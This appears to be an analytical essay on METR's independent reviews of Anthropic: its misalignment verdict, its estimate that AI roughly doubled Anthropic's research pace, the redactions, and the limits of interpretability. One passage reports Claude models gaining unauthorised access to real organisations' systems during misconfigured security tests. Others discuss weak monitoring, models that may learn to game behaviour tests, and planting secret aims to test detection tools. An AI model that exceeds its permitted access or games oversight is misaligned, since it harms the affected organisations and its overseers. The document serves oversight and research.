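Jurkovic and colleagues also called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that the methods behind the verdict would detect a higher risk. This weakens their agreement as evidence, because they might have agreed even if the risk were high. As a hypothetical example, suppose a reader starts out thinking that high and low risk are equally likely, and that reviewers like these would report a low risk 90% of the time when it is low and 60% of the time when it is high. A report of low risk should then raise her confidence that the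 risk is low from 50% to only 60%.

Jurkovic and colleagues saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report, and these led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers still don't know what the examples were, but they now know from the reviewers that the public report on its own probably makes the monitoring look better than it is.

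METR acknowledges that its review was fairly lightweight. It worked only from Anthropic's report, so it had little chance of noticing anything the company had overlooked or left out. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but METR says it made only minor changes in response to the company's comments and changed none of its conclusions.

### Twice as fast, with wide margins

The November assessment covered how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If AI systems help build better AI systems, each new model may arrive before anyone has properly checked the last one.

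Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR made its estimate. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR still didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

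METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence is an index that combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. METR compared how quickly Anthropic's scores on this index rose before and after October 2025. If they had been rising by 10 points a year and then rose by 19, for example, the ratio would be 1.9, which is METR's main estimate. But other calculations gave different results:

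| Calculation | Current pace compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| **Main estimate** | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| **Other ways of analysing the scores** | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| **Including models from all developers** | 1.4 times |

A speedup of 1.1 would mean very little has changed, while 2.9 would mean Anthropic now makes almost three years of its earlier progress in one. METR settled on about two, but said it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. It gave two possible reasons why the result was lower with all developers included: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or the company may tune its models to the tests less than its competitors do.

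METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled and the causes' effects are additive, Anthropic would be working at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the change, but thinks that causes other than AI played a larger part in late 2025.

These results apply to tasks with clear answers. A model can improve twice as fast at such tasks without improving twice as fast at running a research project, so the estimate may not hold for the messier work most relevant to fears of runaway progress.

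### What Anthropic kept back

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice about redactions. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said that confidential details in this evidence might help other developers move faster.

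Anthropic has a better reason for secrecy than a credit agency has for hiding its formula. If rapid AI progress is dangerous, publishing instructions for speeding it up could do real harm. But secrecy also protects Anthropic from its competitors, and an outsider can't tell which motive explains a particular redaction.

METR's terms gave readers some protection, because METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and to say whether its findings depended on that evidence. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, although it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

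A reader with some statistical training can see how far the estimate moves when METR changes its method, and can compare the estimate with the scores of models that are already public. But she has to trust METR about what the hidden evidence shows and how much of the acceleration AI caused. Even if she saw the evidence, she might not be able to settle the matter. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together. Another expert with the same access could reasonably arrive at a different number.

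A second group of experts could examine the same evidence without publishing it. Anthropic already works with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture. For the reason Goldman gave, a second opinion would be most useful if the group chose its own data and formed its view before reading METR's.

Anyone will also be able to check part of the estimate over the next year. If Anthropic keeps improving its models at twice the old pace, the models it releases in that time should reflect this in their scores on public tests. Those scores won't show how much of the improvement came from AI, so that part of the assessment will still depend on trust.

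Redactions on this scale are avoidable. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report. Evidence about whether agents might escape control may be easier to publish than evidence about how to build better models faster. If so, the public will tend to see the least evidence about the areas where a company's research is most successful.

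In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that a naive extrapolation from the November estimate puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves, less than a year away. He adds that the estimates could be wrong, but his readers cannot check them because the evidence is hidden.

### Disagreeing in public

On the same day, METR published a second document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), about what Anthropic had told the public in August. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

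*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, provided that AI is plausibly the cause. So it matters a good deal whether the company describes its acceleration as a factor of two or less than two.

The public version of Anthropic's August report described AI's boost to the company's research as significant but smaller than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was more hesitant. In that version, the company put its central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private report that one leading indicator implied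 an acceleration by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public statement could be accurate and still mislead, because 1.97 is less than two but the measurement is too uncertain to distinguish them. A reader of the public version would have thought the threshold was further away than Anthropic did. Only someone who had read both versions could point this out, and it is probably the most useful thing METR's access has given the public.

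Cotra, who works at METR but hadn't seen the unredacted assessment, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had just told potential investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, the company said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed. METR's criticism may have hastened this statement, but Anthropic was already moving toward that conclusion.

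An earlier disagreement had a clearer effect. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic then prepared changes to the report. METR published its original review alongside an updated one that took the changes into account, and listed the differences. Readers could see that the report had needed correcting, which they would not have learned if METR and Anthropic had settled the matter privately.

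Preparing for a reviewer sometimes exposes a mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but someone had set it up wrongly and connected them to the internet. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR to review, it found a fourth in a set that the search had missed.

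### Who can send the reviewer away

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges replies that a bank can't dismiss its supervisor, whereas Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. METR also has only about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands.

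Gyges doubts METR's independence as well. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. The free tokens are worth a lot of money. Gyges traces $10 million of METR's funding through a programme at the RAND Corporation to Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders are investors in Anthropic. Gyges admits to having no proof that anyone meant the money for METR.

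Gyges wrote in September, before METR published its autumn reviews. In November, while Anthropic was preparing to go public, METR contradicted the company on a sensitive point. That is hard to explain if METR's staff were unwilling to upset their friends. But the dispute was over whether Anthropic should have called 1.97 "roughly two". Reporting that a model was too dangerous to use would take far more courage, and nobody knows whether METR would keep its access if it did.

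The comparison with banks seems wrong. METR can tell the public that Anthropic has crossed a threshold, but it can't make the company act. Auditors in Illinois will at least have a legal claim to the materials they need.

### What Anthropic's own researchers can't explain

Secrecy accounts for only some of METR's uncertainty. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) calls the science of losing control of AI "nascent", which she considers a generous description. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on tests of good behaviour, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on the tests. Cotra thinks nobody can develop safety standards by relying on opaque judgement, including that of evaluators like her colleagues.

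METR has to rely on what a model is still unable to do because researchers cannot look inside it and see what it is aiming at. Anthropic has an interpretability team that studies the internal workings of its models. On its website, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the team describes it as surprising that "nobody really knows how they work internally". The team has made progress on particular abilities. In October 2025, for example, it published a study of the geometric structure that a model uses in a counting task. But a researcher who understands how a model counts may still not know whether it would deceive her.

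On 3 December 2026, Jack Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team is shifting from trying to explain neural networks fully to safety work that can be useful within 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce, but translating a model's internal activity into text is going better. Anthropic already uses tools based on such translation to monitor its models, though the team says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

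A translation of this kind is easier to read than a list of feature scores. The tool also works from activity inside the network rather than from the model's written reasoning, which may leave out what influenced the answer. But the translation is open to Robbins's objection that nobody speaks the original language. Researchers could test the tool by training a model to have a secret aim and checking whether the tool reports it. If it does, they have some reason to trust it, though it might still miss an aim that nobody planted.

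González's experts would have to understand AI before they could teach the public about it. Anthropic's researchers have the weights, the training records and as much technical skill as anyone, and they still can't completely explain any of their models. If Anthropic lifted every redaction, METR could show the public much more of the evidence about how the company's models behave and how fast they are improving, but it still couldn't explain exactly how they work.
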